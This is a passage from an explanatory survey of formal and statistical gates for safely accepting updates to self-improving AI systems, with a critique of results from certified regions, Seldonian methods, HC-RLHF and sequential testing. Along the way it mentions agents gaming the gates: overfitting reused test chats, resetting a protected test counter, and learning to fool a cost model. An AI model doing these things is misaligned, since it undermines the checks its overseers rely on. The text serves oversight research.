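Knowing the next task in advance can let the network learn more from an update. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an ordinary box allowed only 20% accuracy on a second task. With a small sample from that task, the method could estimate which weights mattered most for it and freeze the rest. Accuracy was highest, at 73%, with 82.5% of the weights frozen. Without the sample, the best result was 39%. These are averages over 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points. The guarantee for the first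 task holds in every case.

#### Several tasks in a row

After a second task, the weights must be acceptable for both tasks. The gate computes a box for each task and keeps the intersection. If the first permits a weight between 0.4 and 0.9 and the second between 0.7 and 1.2, the weight must stay between 0.7 and 0.9. Each intersection can only shrink the range available to later updates. If the operator has kept examples from earlier tasks, the method can instead compute a new box around the current weights, which may restore some of that range.

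### How well certified regions work

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues split the ten digits of MNIST into five tasks of two digits each and trained a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. When the network had to tell apart all the digits seen so far, its accuracy over 100 runs was competitive with that of methods that offer no guarantee. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds on average, including 13 seconds to compute the region, compared with 16 seconds for plain training. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they certified only the part of a pretrained network, ResNet18, that turns its internal features into a class. On one version of the test, accuracy was consistently better than that of the other methods, but the guaranteed minimum was below what those methods achieved in practice.

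The content-moderation test used five language models that turn text into lists of numbers (embeddings). The researchers kept those models frozen and trained a single linear layer on top to detect hate speech, starting with the Jigsaw dataset. They certified a minimum accuracy on Jigsaw, then updated the layer on each of five other hate-speech datasets. The certificates often guaranteed that the layer would keep substantial accuracy on Jigsaw, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy on the new dataset. In a similar test, the researchers updated an English sentiment classifier on data covering eight languages. For several of the models, the certified method did about as well as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights but guarantees nothing, and the certified minimum was again above the trivial level.

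The results with language models are therefore proofs about one linear layer. The language models' own weights didn't change, so the tests don't show that the method could certify an update to the models themselves.

### The statistical step inside the proof

The definition of T refers to an average over all the data the network will ever meet, and nobody has all that data. The interval proof covers every network in the box, but only on a finite sample of examples. To get from the sample to the average, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. For an error between 0 and 1, N independent examples and a test level α, the worst-case error on the sample must be no more than

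e − √(ln(1/α) / 2N).

Suppose the shop allows 10% error and accepts a 5% chance that the sample is misleading. With 1,000 examples the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so the worst-case error on the sample must be at most 6.1%. With 100 examples the correction is 12.2 points, so even a perfect score on the sample can't certify that the error is within 10%.

The sample must come from the same source as the future data, and it must not have been used to choose the region, since the region may otherwise fit peculiarities of that sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' theory requires held-out examples, but their published algorithm uses one dataset both for training and for computing the region. A strict gate would base the final certificate on fresh data.

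When an environment has finitely many states, a proof can cover every relevant state instead of a sample. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified regions to small grid games such as Frozen Lake, in which an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice. The researchers list every square where some move could lead into a hole and require the agent's top-ranked move to be safe on all of them. A square passes their test if its M safe moves have a total probability above M/(M + 1). The most probable safe move then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), and all the unsafe moves together have less than that, so the agent's top-ranked move must be safe.

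They then trained the agent on a second map. In Poisoned Apple, the other game, the agent collects good apples and avoids bad ones. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| After training on the second map | No constraint | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: risky squares on the first map with a safe first choice | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| Frozen Lake: safe runs on the first map | 10% | 60% | 100% |
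| Frozen Lake: reward on the second map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: risky states on the first map with a safe first choice | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Poisoned Apple: reward on the second map | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

A few wrong choices can make most runs unsafe. In the "no constraint" column, the agent still chose safely on 88% of the risky squares, but nine runs in ten went through a hole. SafeAdapt kept the safety property without reducing reward on the second map, but in Poisoned Apple the agent's reward on the first map fell from 1.96 to 0.91. The proof also assumes that the agent always takes its top-ranked move, whereas language models often choose their words at random from a probability distribution.

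### The safe ball

Scrivens's distance rule, the alternative to classifier gates, also certifies a region of weights. The region is a ball around the current weights with radius r = m / L, where m is the safety margin and L is an upper bound on how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. If the weights change by less than r, the behaviour changes by less than L · r = m, so it stays within the safety margin.

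In Scrivens's main example, a simulated robot controlled by 240 weights stays at least 0.326 units from every obstacle in the test scenarios. With L = 44.57, the radius is 0.326 / 44.57 = 0.0073, which limits the total change in the weights, measured as a straight-line distance. If all 240 weights change equally, each may move by 0.0073 / √240, or about 0.0005. Checking a candidate took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for the full simulation.

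The proof depends on L. In this example, Scrivens estimated L by trying 300 changes to the weights and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5. Such an estimate can miss the worst direction in which to change the weights. Scrivens also calculated constants from the controller's equations, and they were much larger.

| Weights | Margin | Estimated L | Radius | Calculated L | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
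| 84 | 0.481 | 7.64 | 0.0629 | 53.6 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 0.292 | 11.16 | 0.0262 | 141.1 | 0.0021 |
| 2,688 | 0.316 | 9.12 | 0.0346 | 1,849 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 0.203 | 8.50 | 0.0238 | 6,533 | 0.00003 |

For the largest controller, the calculated constant gives a radius about 800 times smaller than the estimate does. Scrivens calls the guarantee unconditional for these calculated constants. That claim may be too strong, because the calculation as described follows the incumbent's own path, and a proof needs a bound that holds for every controller in the ball. For a 240-weight controller, a cruder formula that doesn't rely on that path gave a constant of 3,227 instead of 112, which would make the radius a further 29 times smaller.

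#### Moving the ball

When an update reaches the edge of the ball, the gate can measure the margin and the sensitivity again and draw a new ball around the new weights, which allows further updates. Scrivens calls this ball chaining. In a test on a simulated robot arm, the weights moved through ten balls, the gate accepted no unsafe updates, and the average reward improved by 4.31 points.

With obstacles added, the margin in one run fell from 0.046 to 0.001 as the arm learned to pass closer to them. In one of five runs, the gate accepted six unsafe updates in 400 checks. The gate cannot accept an unsafe update if the margin and the constant are both correct, so at least one was wrong.

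#### Language models

Scrivens also tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. Training used LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and changes only added ones, in this case 147,456 of them. The model counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value of 16.3. This criterion tests competence and has little to do with harm.

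The margin was 16.31 and the estimated constant 0.168, including a fivefold safety factor. The formula gives a radius of 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the size of the trained weights. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 outside it. The gate therefore accepted 50 of 142 safe changes, or 35%. Random changes are also a mild test, because with so many dimensions they rarely point in a harmful direction, whereas training moves the weights in a chosen direction. Scrivens lists the lack of adversarial tests as a limitation.

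A formula for transformers, the type of network behind language models, gives a radius of 0.00018 per layer for GPT-2, enough for three or four training steps. This figure also seems too large, because Scrivens's derivation multiplies each layer's constant by the amount by which all later layers can amplify a change, and the published constants omit that factor.

The largest experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion weights. LoRA training added about 1.26 million weights and adjusted only those. The safety test was a set of ten adversarial prompts. Of the 200 training steps, 158 fell within the ball and were accepted without running the test. The other 42 were tested and passed, as did the final model.

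Scrivens then repeated the run with 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The ball accepted 151 steps, and 20 of the 49 test runs failed. The final model scored 0.98, which Scrivens records as not safe. A sound gate that undid every rejected step would have ended with a safe model.

The margin is a likely cause. The radius in the first Qwen run, 0.0110, is a margin of 1.0 divided by an estimated constant of 90.59. But if 0.98 counts as unsafe, a model that scores 1.0 has a margin of at most 0.02, which would make the ball at least 50 times smaller. More fundamentally, no finite constant L bounds the share of prompts a model handles safely, because that share changes in jumps when a tiny change in weights turns a refusal into compliance. A gate could use a smoother quantity, such as the probability of refusing, but it would still need a proven constant for that quantity. Scrivens calls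 computing such constants for large language models the key open problem.

### How far this is from proving honesty

All the methods that preserve a property require the current model to have it already. The current model's weights must be safe to serve as the centre of a certified region, and must satisfy the property with a positive margin to have a safe ball around them. Nobody has established that any frontier model is honest in the sense that matters here, so there is no certified starting point from which to measure an update.

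Honesty also has no formula like φ. A person can record in advance whether a document is forged, but whether a model is honest depends on what it has reason to believe and on the impression it gives over a whole conversation. A judging model could score honesty, but the proof would then be about the judge's score, and the bounds would have to pass through the judge as well. They would also have to cover text generation, where each word becomes part of the input for the next, and interval bounds are already loose after a few layers.

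The sample is another obstacle, because a guarantee about average honesty on last year's questions still allows a model to lie on the rare question where lying benefits it. Similarly, the refund shortcut is correct for 98% of requests but wrong for the rest.

Certified regions look more useful for small components with a clearly defined task. The refund shop could keep its language model frozen, put a contract around the refund tool, and certify a region for the small classifier that detects forged documents. It could then retrain the classifier every week within that region, with a guaranteed minimum accuracy on older kinds of forgery, as long as the region leaves room to learn new ones.

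## Statistical guarantees for one update

Interval bounds loosen with every layer of a network, so they give little information about a large language model. A statistical gate instead runs the candidate on a sample of cases, counts the harms and calculates how high the true harm rate could be. Because this calculation uses only the candidate's outputs, it works for a model of any size, but it always leaves some chance of accepting a bad candidate.

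### From performance to harm

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh developed a gate of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a policy, its rule for choosing actions, from rewards. The user picks a performance floor and a test level α, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy that performs below the floor is at most α. They tested it on two standard toy problems and on a digital marketing task with real data.

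The algorithm estimates a candidate's performance from records of the incumbent's decisions, without running the candidate. Suppose the incumbent offered a discount to 10% of customers and the candidate would offer it to 40%. Each recorded discount then counts four times. These ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions, so a record with ten decisions, each twice as likely under the candidate, counts 1,024 times. A few such records can dominate the average, and *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) explains that this makes it hard to calculate reliable confidence intervals.

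A floor on performance would not stop the refund shortcut, which raises ratings. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the method to any harm the user can measure. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Let D be the data, a(D) the version that algorithm a returns, and g a function that is above zero when a version behaves unacceptably. The algorithm must satisfy

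Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − α.

For the shop, g could be the share of refund requests in which the agent pays an impostor, minus a limit of 5%. The user must be able to recognise a harmful outcome but does not need to know which versions of the agent would cause it.

Only the data are random in this formula, since a given version either meets the limit or does not. With α = 5%, if somebody repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh data, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unacceptable version. (If the same gate runs k times, the chance of at least one bad acceptance can reach kα, as Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, points out.)

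An accepted update can be much less than 95% likely to be safe, even if the gate accepts only 5% of unsafe updates. Suppose 900 of a proposer's 1,000 candidates are unsafe, and the gate accepts 5% of those and half of the safe ones. It then accepts 45 unsafe updates and 50 safe ones, so nearly half of the accepted updates are unsafe.

### Choosing and testing on separate data

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

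1. Split the data into two parts, D₁ and D₂. In the grade experiment described below, D₁ held 20% of the data and D₂ held 80%.
2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use D₂ to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm.
4. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Splitting the data prevents a candidate from passing only because it was selected for a lucky result. If 100 unacceptable candidates each had an independent 5% chance of passing on the same data, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. In step 2, the t-test version of the algorithm also doubles the predicted margin of error for the final test, because a candidate that only just passes on D₁ would often fail on D₂.

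For a gate on updates, "No Solution Found" means the current system stays in use. Users also need to know how often this happens, since a gate that rejects every update is trivially sound. Thomas and colleagues note that the approach may not suit problems where a new decision must be made.

As with certified regions, the test cases must be independent, come from the same source as future cases and play no part in choosing the candidate. D₂ therefore belongs in the protected layer. The harm measure must also be correct.

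### How many test cases the shop needs

For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a correction of 3.9 percentage points, the same as for certified regions. The upper bound is the observed harm rate plus this correction. The gate can therefore certify a harm rate of at most 5% only if the observed rate is about 1.1% or less, which means no more than 11 harms.

If the candidate is the refund shortcut and 2% of requests come from impostors, about 20 harms are expected in 1,000 cases, and the chance of 11 or fewer is only about 2%. The gate therefore nearly always rejects the shortcut even though a 2% harm rate is within the limit, and it does so only because the bound is imprecise.

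Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it covers any measure between 0 and 1. When each case is either harmful or harmless, an exact binomial calculation allows up to 38 harms. A gate using that limit would accept the shortcut almost every time, as would a gate with a five-point margin.

A common alternative is Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the results follows a bell curve. Here it allows 39 harms, and a candidate with a true harm rate of 5% would pass about 6% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on such approximations. The approximation can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. On an artificial hiring problem, their Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 records to return a solution more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 10,000.

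### Student grades and insulin doses

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach by predicting the average grades of 43,303 Brazilian students in their first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4, from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 points between the average errors. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm had to keep this gap within 0.05 points with 95% confidence. Its three variants always returned a solution and had gaps of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.01, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall than those of the standard methods.

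These results are a weak test of the 95% figure, because the researchers left out one student at a time, so the training sets were almost identical. In a second experiment, which tested the figure better, the algorithms predicted whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness, with 250 random samples at each sample size. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms broke the fairness limit in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and sample size. Two existing methods for fair classification each broke it in more than 5% of trials in some settings.

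The insulin experiment is closer to a gate on self-updates, because the algorithm revises a policy already in use. The policy calculates how much insulin a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal, using their blood sugar, the carbohydrates in the meal and two personal settings. The existing policy drew these settings at random each day from a range that a doctor might choose. Each of 27 candidate policies used a different part of that range, a quarter of its size. The constraint required 95% confidence that a new policy would not increase low blood sugar, which can cause confusion, coma or death.

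Because there were only 27 candidates, the researchers tested them all on the same records instead of splitting the data. They divided α by 28, with one share for each candidate and one for the estimate of the incumbent's own harm, so each test had a significance level of about 0.18%.

In 200 trials on a simulated patient, the algorithm never chose a policy that increased low blood sugar. The same search without the constraint often did so when it had little data. The constraint was only a small hindrance, since the algorithm sometimes found an acceptable improvement after one month of data and always did after about five.

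However, time spent with high blood sugar, which also harms patients, rose because the first constraint did not cover it. When the researchers constrained high blood sugar instead, every candidate either broke the constraint or lowered the overall score, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. The statistical method worked in both cases.

### Training a language model under a harm limit

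Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses separate choices about helpfulness and harm to train two scoring models: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. It then trains the language model to raise the reward while keeping

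average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the user's limit. The term with K makes training stricter than the final test, so that the candidate is likely to pass. That test calculates a t-test upper bound on the average cost over held-out prompts and returns the model only if the bound is low enough.

The theorem states that the probability that the method returns a model whose expected cost exceeds τ is at most α. It assumes that the average cost follows a bell curve and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The published pseudocode compares the bound with zero instead of τ, so it provides the guarantee only when τ is zero.

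The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times on the smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with α = 10%. No run returned a model above the limit, which is barely enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Every candidate passed the final test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would stop a bad one.

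They then trained Llama3.2-3B once at each of five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. It also judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

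The method certifies the average score from the cost model, which differs from a harm rate in two ways. First, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If harmless answers score −5 and harmful ones +10, the average stays at or below zero as long as no more than a third of the answers are harmful.

Second, the cost model's zero point is arbitrary because the model learns only from comparisons, and adding 100 to every score would fit them equally well. Safe RLHF includes extra training terms that push the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down, but HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. An operator would have to set τ using answers that people had individually labelled harmful or harmless. Even then, a model trained against a cost model may learn to get low scores from it without becoming less harmful.

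### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, neither accept nor reject a new policy outright. They blend it with an incumbent whose harm is already within the limit. If π₀(x) is the probability that the incumbent takes action x, and π(x) is the new policy's probability, the blended policy takes x with a probability proportional to

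min( π(x), β · π₀(x) ).

The number β controls how far the blend may depart from the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent pays without an identity check on 2% of requests, while the new policy does so on 60%. With β = 3, the two terms are 0.06 for paying without a check and 0.40 for checking first. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives a 13% chance of paying without a check. With β = 1, the chance is 4.8%. If the incumbent never takes an action, the blend never takes it either.

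To choose β, the method starts from a value so small that the blend is identical to the incumbent, then raises it step by step. At each step it estimates the blend's harm by reweighting past records, and adds an allowance for the next case as if that case would turn out as badly as possible. It stops before the estimate exceeds the user's limit h. The guarantee is

expected harm ≤ h + max(h, B − h) · ε,

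where B is the greatest harm one action can do and ε measures how much β would change if one record were different. With h = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, expected harm is at most 11.8%.

This is weaker than a Seldonian guarantee in that it averages over all the records the operator might have collected. An unlucky set can therefore produce a policy well above the limit, and the theorem does not bound how often this happens. The exact weights also require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem does not cover.

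Prinster and colleagues tried the method on a language model with 14 million parameters that proposed changes to artificial sequences, a stand-in for protein design. Without the method, more than 80% of the model's proposals soon broke the task's rules, but the method kept that share in line with the chosen limit. Limits above 60% led to slightly better sequences than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a broken rule here only wastes an attempt, and no shop would tolerate wrong refunds at such a rate. In a separate test on three datasets, where a program chose which examples to learn from, the method kept violations to a 20% limit.

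The paper also tests a related method on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. That method leaves the language model unchanged and sets a confidence threshold for deleting doubtful claims. It kept the share of false claims at or below each target while retaining at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

### When the cases change

All these guarantees cover only cases like the ones in the sample. An update can change which cases arrive, and sampling more old chats would not show that change in advance. For example, the shortcut has a harm rate of 2% because 2% of refund requests come from impostors. Once impostors learn that an order number is enough, their share of requests might rise to 20%, and the harm rate would rise with it.

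Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for language models, whose users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring incoming cases for changes and recalibrating in response. This helps with gradual change, but recalibration can begin only after some new cases have arrived. The shop could also pay testers to act as fraudsters, though the result would then depend on the testers' skill.

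### Rare harms

If a candidate causes harm with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no harm in N trials is (1 − p)^N. To certify a rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, the gate needs

0.9999^N ≤ 0.05,

which gives N = 29,956, or about 30,000 clean trials. A single harm raises the requirement to about 47,400. The table compares this exact calculation with Hoeffding's inequality.

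| Harm rate to rule out | Clean trials needed, exact | Clean trials needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 1.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 150 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 1.5 trillion |

The t-test fails when every trial is clean. The results don't vary, so the margin of error and the upper bound are both zero. After ten clean trials, a gate that used the t-test would certify any limit, however low.

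A candidate also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a true harm rate of 1 in 20,000 would get through 30,000 trials without a harm only 22% of the time. A candidate would need a rate of about 1 in 285,000 to pass 90% of the time.

Software can easily run 30,000 simulated chats, but they may not be independent. If a language model writes 300 variations on each of 100 scenarios, the sample may give little more information than 100 independent trials, because a candidate that handles one version of a scenario correctly will probably handle the others too. The results also need scoring, and if a judging model misses one harm in five, a certified harm rate of 1 in 10,000 would really be 1 in 8,000.

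Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on the harm. At just under 1 harm per 10,000 chats, an agent that handles a million chats a day could cause almost 100 harms daily. If each is a refund to the wrong person, the shop can repay the customer. But if the agent could publish the whole customer database in a single chat, no feasible number of clean trials would be enough, and the shop would do better to remove the agent's access to it.

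## Statistical guarantees over a long run of updates

A statistical test limits the risk of error in a single decision, but a self-improving agent may need hundreds of decisions. Even if each test is sound on its own, the guarantee can fail over the whole run because the chance of at least one error grows, the small losses that each test permits add up, and reused test data is no longer independent of the updates being tested.

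If an agent proposes 40 useless updates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

Permitted losses add up too. If a gate with a five-point non-inferiority margin compares each candidate with the version just before it, ten updates that each lower the score by four points can together lower it by 40.

Reusing test data causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose the shop tests every candidate on the same 40 chats. The agent can learn a little about those chats from each verdict, even if it never sees them. After enough rounds, its workflow may suit those 40 customers better than it suits others.

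### Gradual decline

Statisticians call the slow build-up of permitted losses "bio-creep". The term comes from drug trials in which each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same process for diagnostic software. They tracked sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears.

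An update counts as acceptable if neither measure falls by more than five points and at least one rises. In one simulation, each proposed model gains 1.25 points on one measure and loses 2.5 on the other, and the manufacturer alternates which measure gains. Each step is acceptable, but every two steps lower both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed models improve for 15 steps and then alternate between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the final sensitivity, averaged over 50 runs.

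| What the gate compares a candidate with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| The last accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version accepted so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Nothing (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |

In a simulation of steady decline, the gate that compared candidates only with the last accepted version let through about nine updates, and the software lost seven points on both measures. A gate that compared candidates with the original version prevented this. But once the software had improved, a candidate could lose much of the improvement and still beat the original, so in the other simulation this gate ended with only half the gain that the other gates kept.

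The policy in the third row did well both times. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 steps. As old tests leave the window, their share of this allowance becomes available again. This is weaker than a limit on the whole run, since ten windows could contain two bad approvals on average. With an unlimited window, the allowance never comes back, and later tests become so strict that hardly anything passes, a problem known as "alpha-death".

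A cautious gate also delays good updates. When every candidate raised both measures by four points, sensitivity over the run averaged 75.3% under this policy, 77.1% under the gate that used the last accepted version, and 79.0% with no gate.

### Testing by betting

Many self-improving agents keep a change whenever the score on a small test set goes up. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces this rule with a bet. The gate runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same cases. It counts a case as a win if only the candidate is right, counts it as a loss if only the incumbent is right, and ignores the rest.

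The gate starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of its current stake on a win each time, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. The gate accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the cases run out first.

Seven straight wins bring the stake to 17.1 and an eighth brings it to 25.6, so acceptance takes at least eight disagreements. If there is one loss along the way, it takes ten wins.

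The threshold of 20 corresponds to a test level of 5%. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are no more likely than losses, so the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, such a stake, starting at 1, has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. Because this bound covers the whole run, the gate can check the stake after every case and stop as soon as the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, stopping at a favourable moment would raise the error rate.

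ZayxShawn tried PACE on three small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems, while another model suggested changes to their prompts. The test set had 40 questions, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether accepted changes had helped. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the usual rule accepted three changes per run, 30% of which did not help, while PACE accepted only the real improvement. Accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 with the usual rule, but with five runs this difference is within the noise. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it could stop early.

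In the other experiment, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied at random. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, at least 72% of them useless or harmful, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of cases did about as well as PACE in both experiments, so most of the benefit came from using a statistical test at all.

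PACE can miss small improvements. When the planted gain was only 18 points, it captured 14 of them. When half the stake is bet each time, the stake grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but its stake tends towards zero, so testing it on more cases rarely helps.

ZayxShawn states that the 5% limit on wrong acceptances applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so a run of 40 useless candidates could still include at least one wrong acceptance most of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover the case where the proposer learns from repeated use of the same 40 questions. The experiments suggest this did little damage in short runs with small models, but they can't show that it would stay harmless over thousands of rounds.

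### An error budget for the whole run

The statistical Gödel machine extends the guarantee to the run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the original machine's proof with a statistical test that the candidate scores higher than the incumbent. The operator chooses an error budget δ, and the kth test gets the level

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. The levels never add up to more than 5%, however many tests follow, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … = 1.

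The theorem states that

Pr(the gate ever accepts a candidate that is no improvement) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ.

The proof adds up the risks of the individual tests, so the tests don't have to be independent, and the proposer may learn from every earlier result. But each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, which usually means fixing the candidate before drawing fresh cases. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their share of the allowed risk. The count k belongs in the protected layer because an agent that could reset it to 1 would get another 2.5% risk allowance each time.

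If the gate uses the same score throughout, then with 95% probability every accepted update raises the true score. Because the gate allows no margin for losses, bio-creep can't occur in that score.

Wu and colleagues tested the budget on choosing a setting for a program that approximates integrals, a problem small enough for them to know the right answers. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 proposals. A gate that accepted any proposal that did better on eight sampled tasks wrongly accepted at least one in 76.5% of the runs, whereas no run with the budget had a wrong acceptance. The final success rate was also higher with the budget, at 77.7% against 75.8%, but the budget required nearly nine times as many comparisons.

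That experiment shows the value of a proper test more than that of the budget, because separate tests at 5% each also produced no wrong acceptances, at slightly lower cost. In a second set of simulations, with candidates that helped, harmed or did nothing, the gate wrongly accepted an update in 3.35% to 3.95% of runs with separate tests and in 0.15% to 0.20% with the budget. The rate for separate tests was far below 87% because that figure assumes that every candidate is useless and every test wrongly accepts at the full 5% rate. Nearly all the wrong acceptances that the budget prevented were of updates with no effect. The budget also blocked real improvements. When all the gains were small, the gate accepted about 0.3 improvements per run with the budget and 1.3 without it.

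Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on an image classifier for two rounds of training. The first candidate was 11.9 points more accurate than the incumbent on 25,000 randomly drawn images, and the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.43 points higher than the incumbent during development, but it scored 0.016 points lower on a new draw of 25,000 images, so the gate kept the incumbent.

### Evidence that grows with each test

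Since the levels shrink, later candidates need more evidence. For a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number of cases:

n > (2/μ²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))².

Here μ is the candidate's true gain and β is the chance of missing it. The table uses a gain of five points (μ = 0.05), a 90% chance of accepting the candidate (β = 0.10) and a total budget of 5%.

| Test number | Test level | Cases needed |
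|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 14,700 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 20,100 |
| 10,000 | 5 in 10 billion | 30,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 in 100 trillion | 39,800 |

The number of cases per test rises slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the level. The hundredth test has a level 5,050 times stricter than the first but needs only about twice as many cases. Still, the first hundred tests together need about 1.8 million fresh cases. They would need 25 times as many for gains of one point instead of five. A sharper test could reduce these numbers.

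The table seems to contradict Scrivens's theorem. The levels shrink roughly as 1/k², and for such schedules the theorem limits a classifier to a finite expected number of good acceptances. Yet a gate that follows the table accepts each five-point improvement with 90% probability, however late it arrives. If such improvements kept coming, the expected number of acceptances would grow without limit.

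Both results are correct because they make different assumptions about evidence. Scrivens's theorem assumes that the constant C in TPR ≤ C · δ^β stays the same from one update to the next. (β is an exponent here, not the chance of missing a gain.) If the gate tests each new candidate on more cases than the last, good and bad candidates become easier to tell apart, and C grows. In the bell-curve model, accepting 90% of good candidates requires a separation of about 3.2 at the first test, 5.7 at the hundredth and 8.7 at the millionth. Separation grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the gate can reach these values by adding cases.

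A gate with a fixed amount of evidence per test can accept only a limited number of updates on average, however long it runs. Wu and colleagues prove that if no possible test result is more than C times as likely for the actual candidate as for a candidate with no effect, a gate with budget δ accepts at most C · δ updates in expectation over an unlimited run. If each test uses ten cases that the candidate can only win or lose, C is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a gate with a 5% budget accepts at most about 51 updates on average.

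With 512 cases per test, this ceiling has more than 150 digits, which is too large to be useful. Practical problems start much earlier. For a gain of 0.10 in their simulation, the best possible test on 512 cases would accept the candidate 62% of the time if it came first, 15% if tenth and 4% if fortieth.

### When improvements run out

A gate that requires each update to improve a score can pass only a limited number of improvements of a given size, however much evidence is available. On a score from 0 to 100%, an agent can make at most 20 improvements of five points each. A longer series must include smaller improvements, and the number of cases required by the formula grows with the inverse square of the gain. If the kth update adds 1/[k(k + 1)] of the full scale, the hundredth adds about 0.01 points and requires about 5 billion cases. This limit doesn't apply to a gate that requires only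 safety.

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse this slowdown for agents that rewrite the software around a fixed model. They prove that, for any test with a fixed error rate, the expected amount of testing needed to validate a further gain grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap as the score gets close to perfect.

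Their own gate separates tasks that the incumbent fails from tasks on which it succeeds. If Z is the incumbent's failure rate, L the contribution of the fixes to the overall score, and D the average change, up or down, on tasks that used to work, then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) · D.

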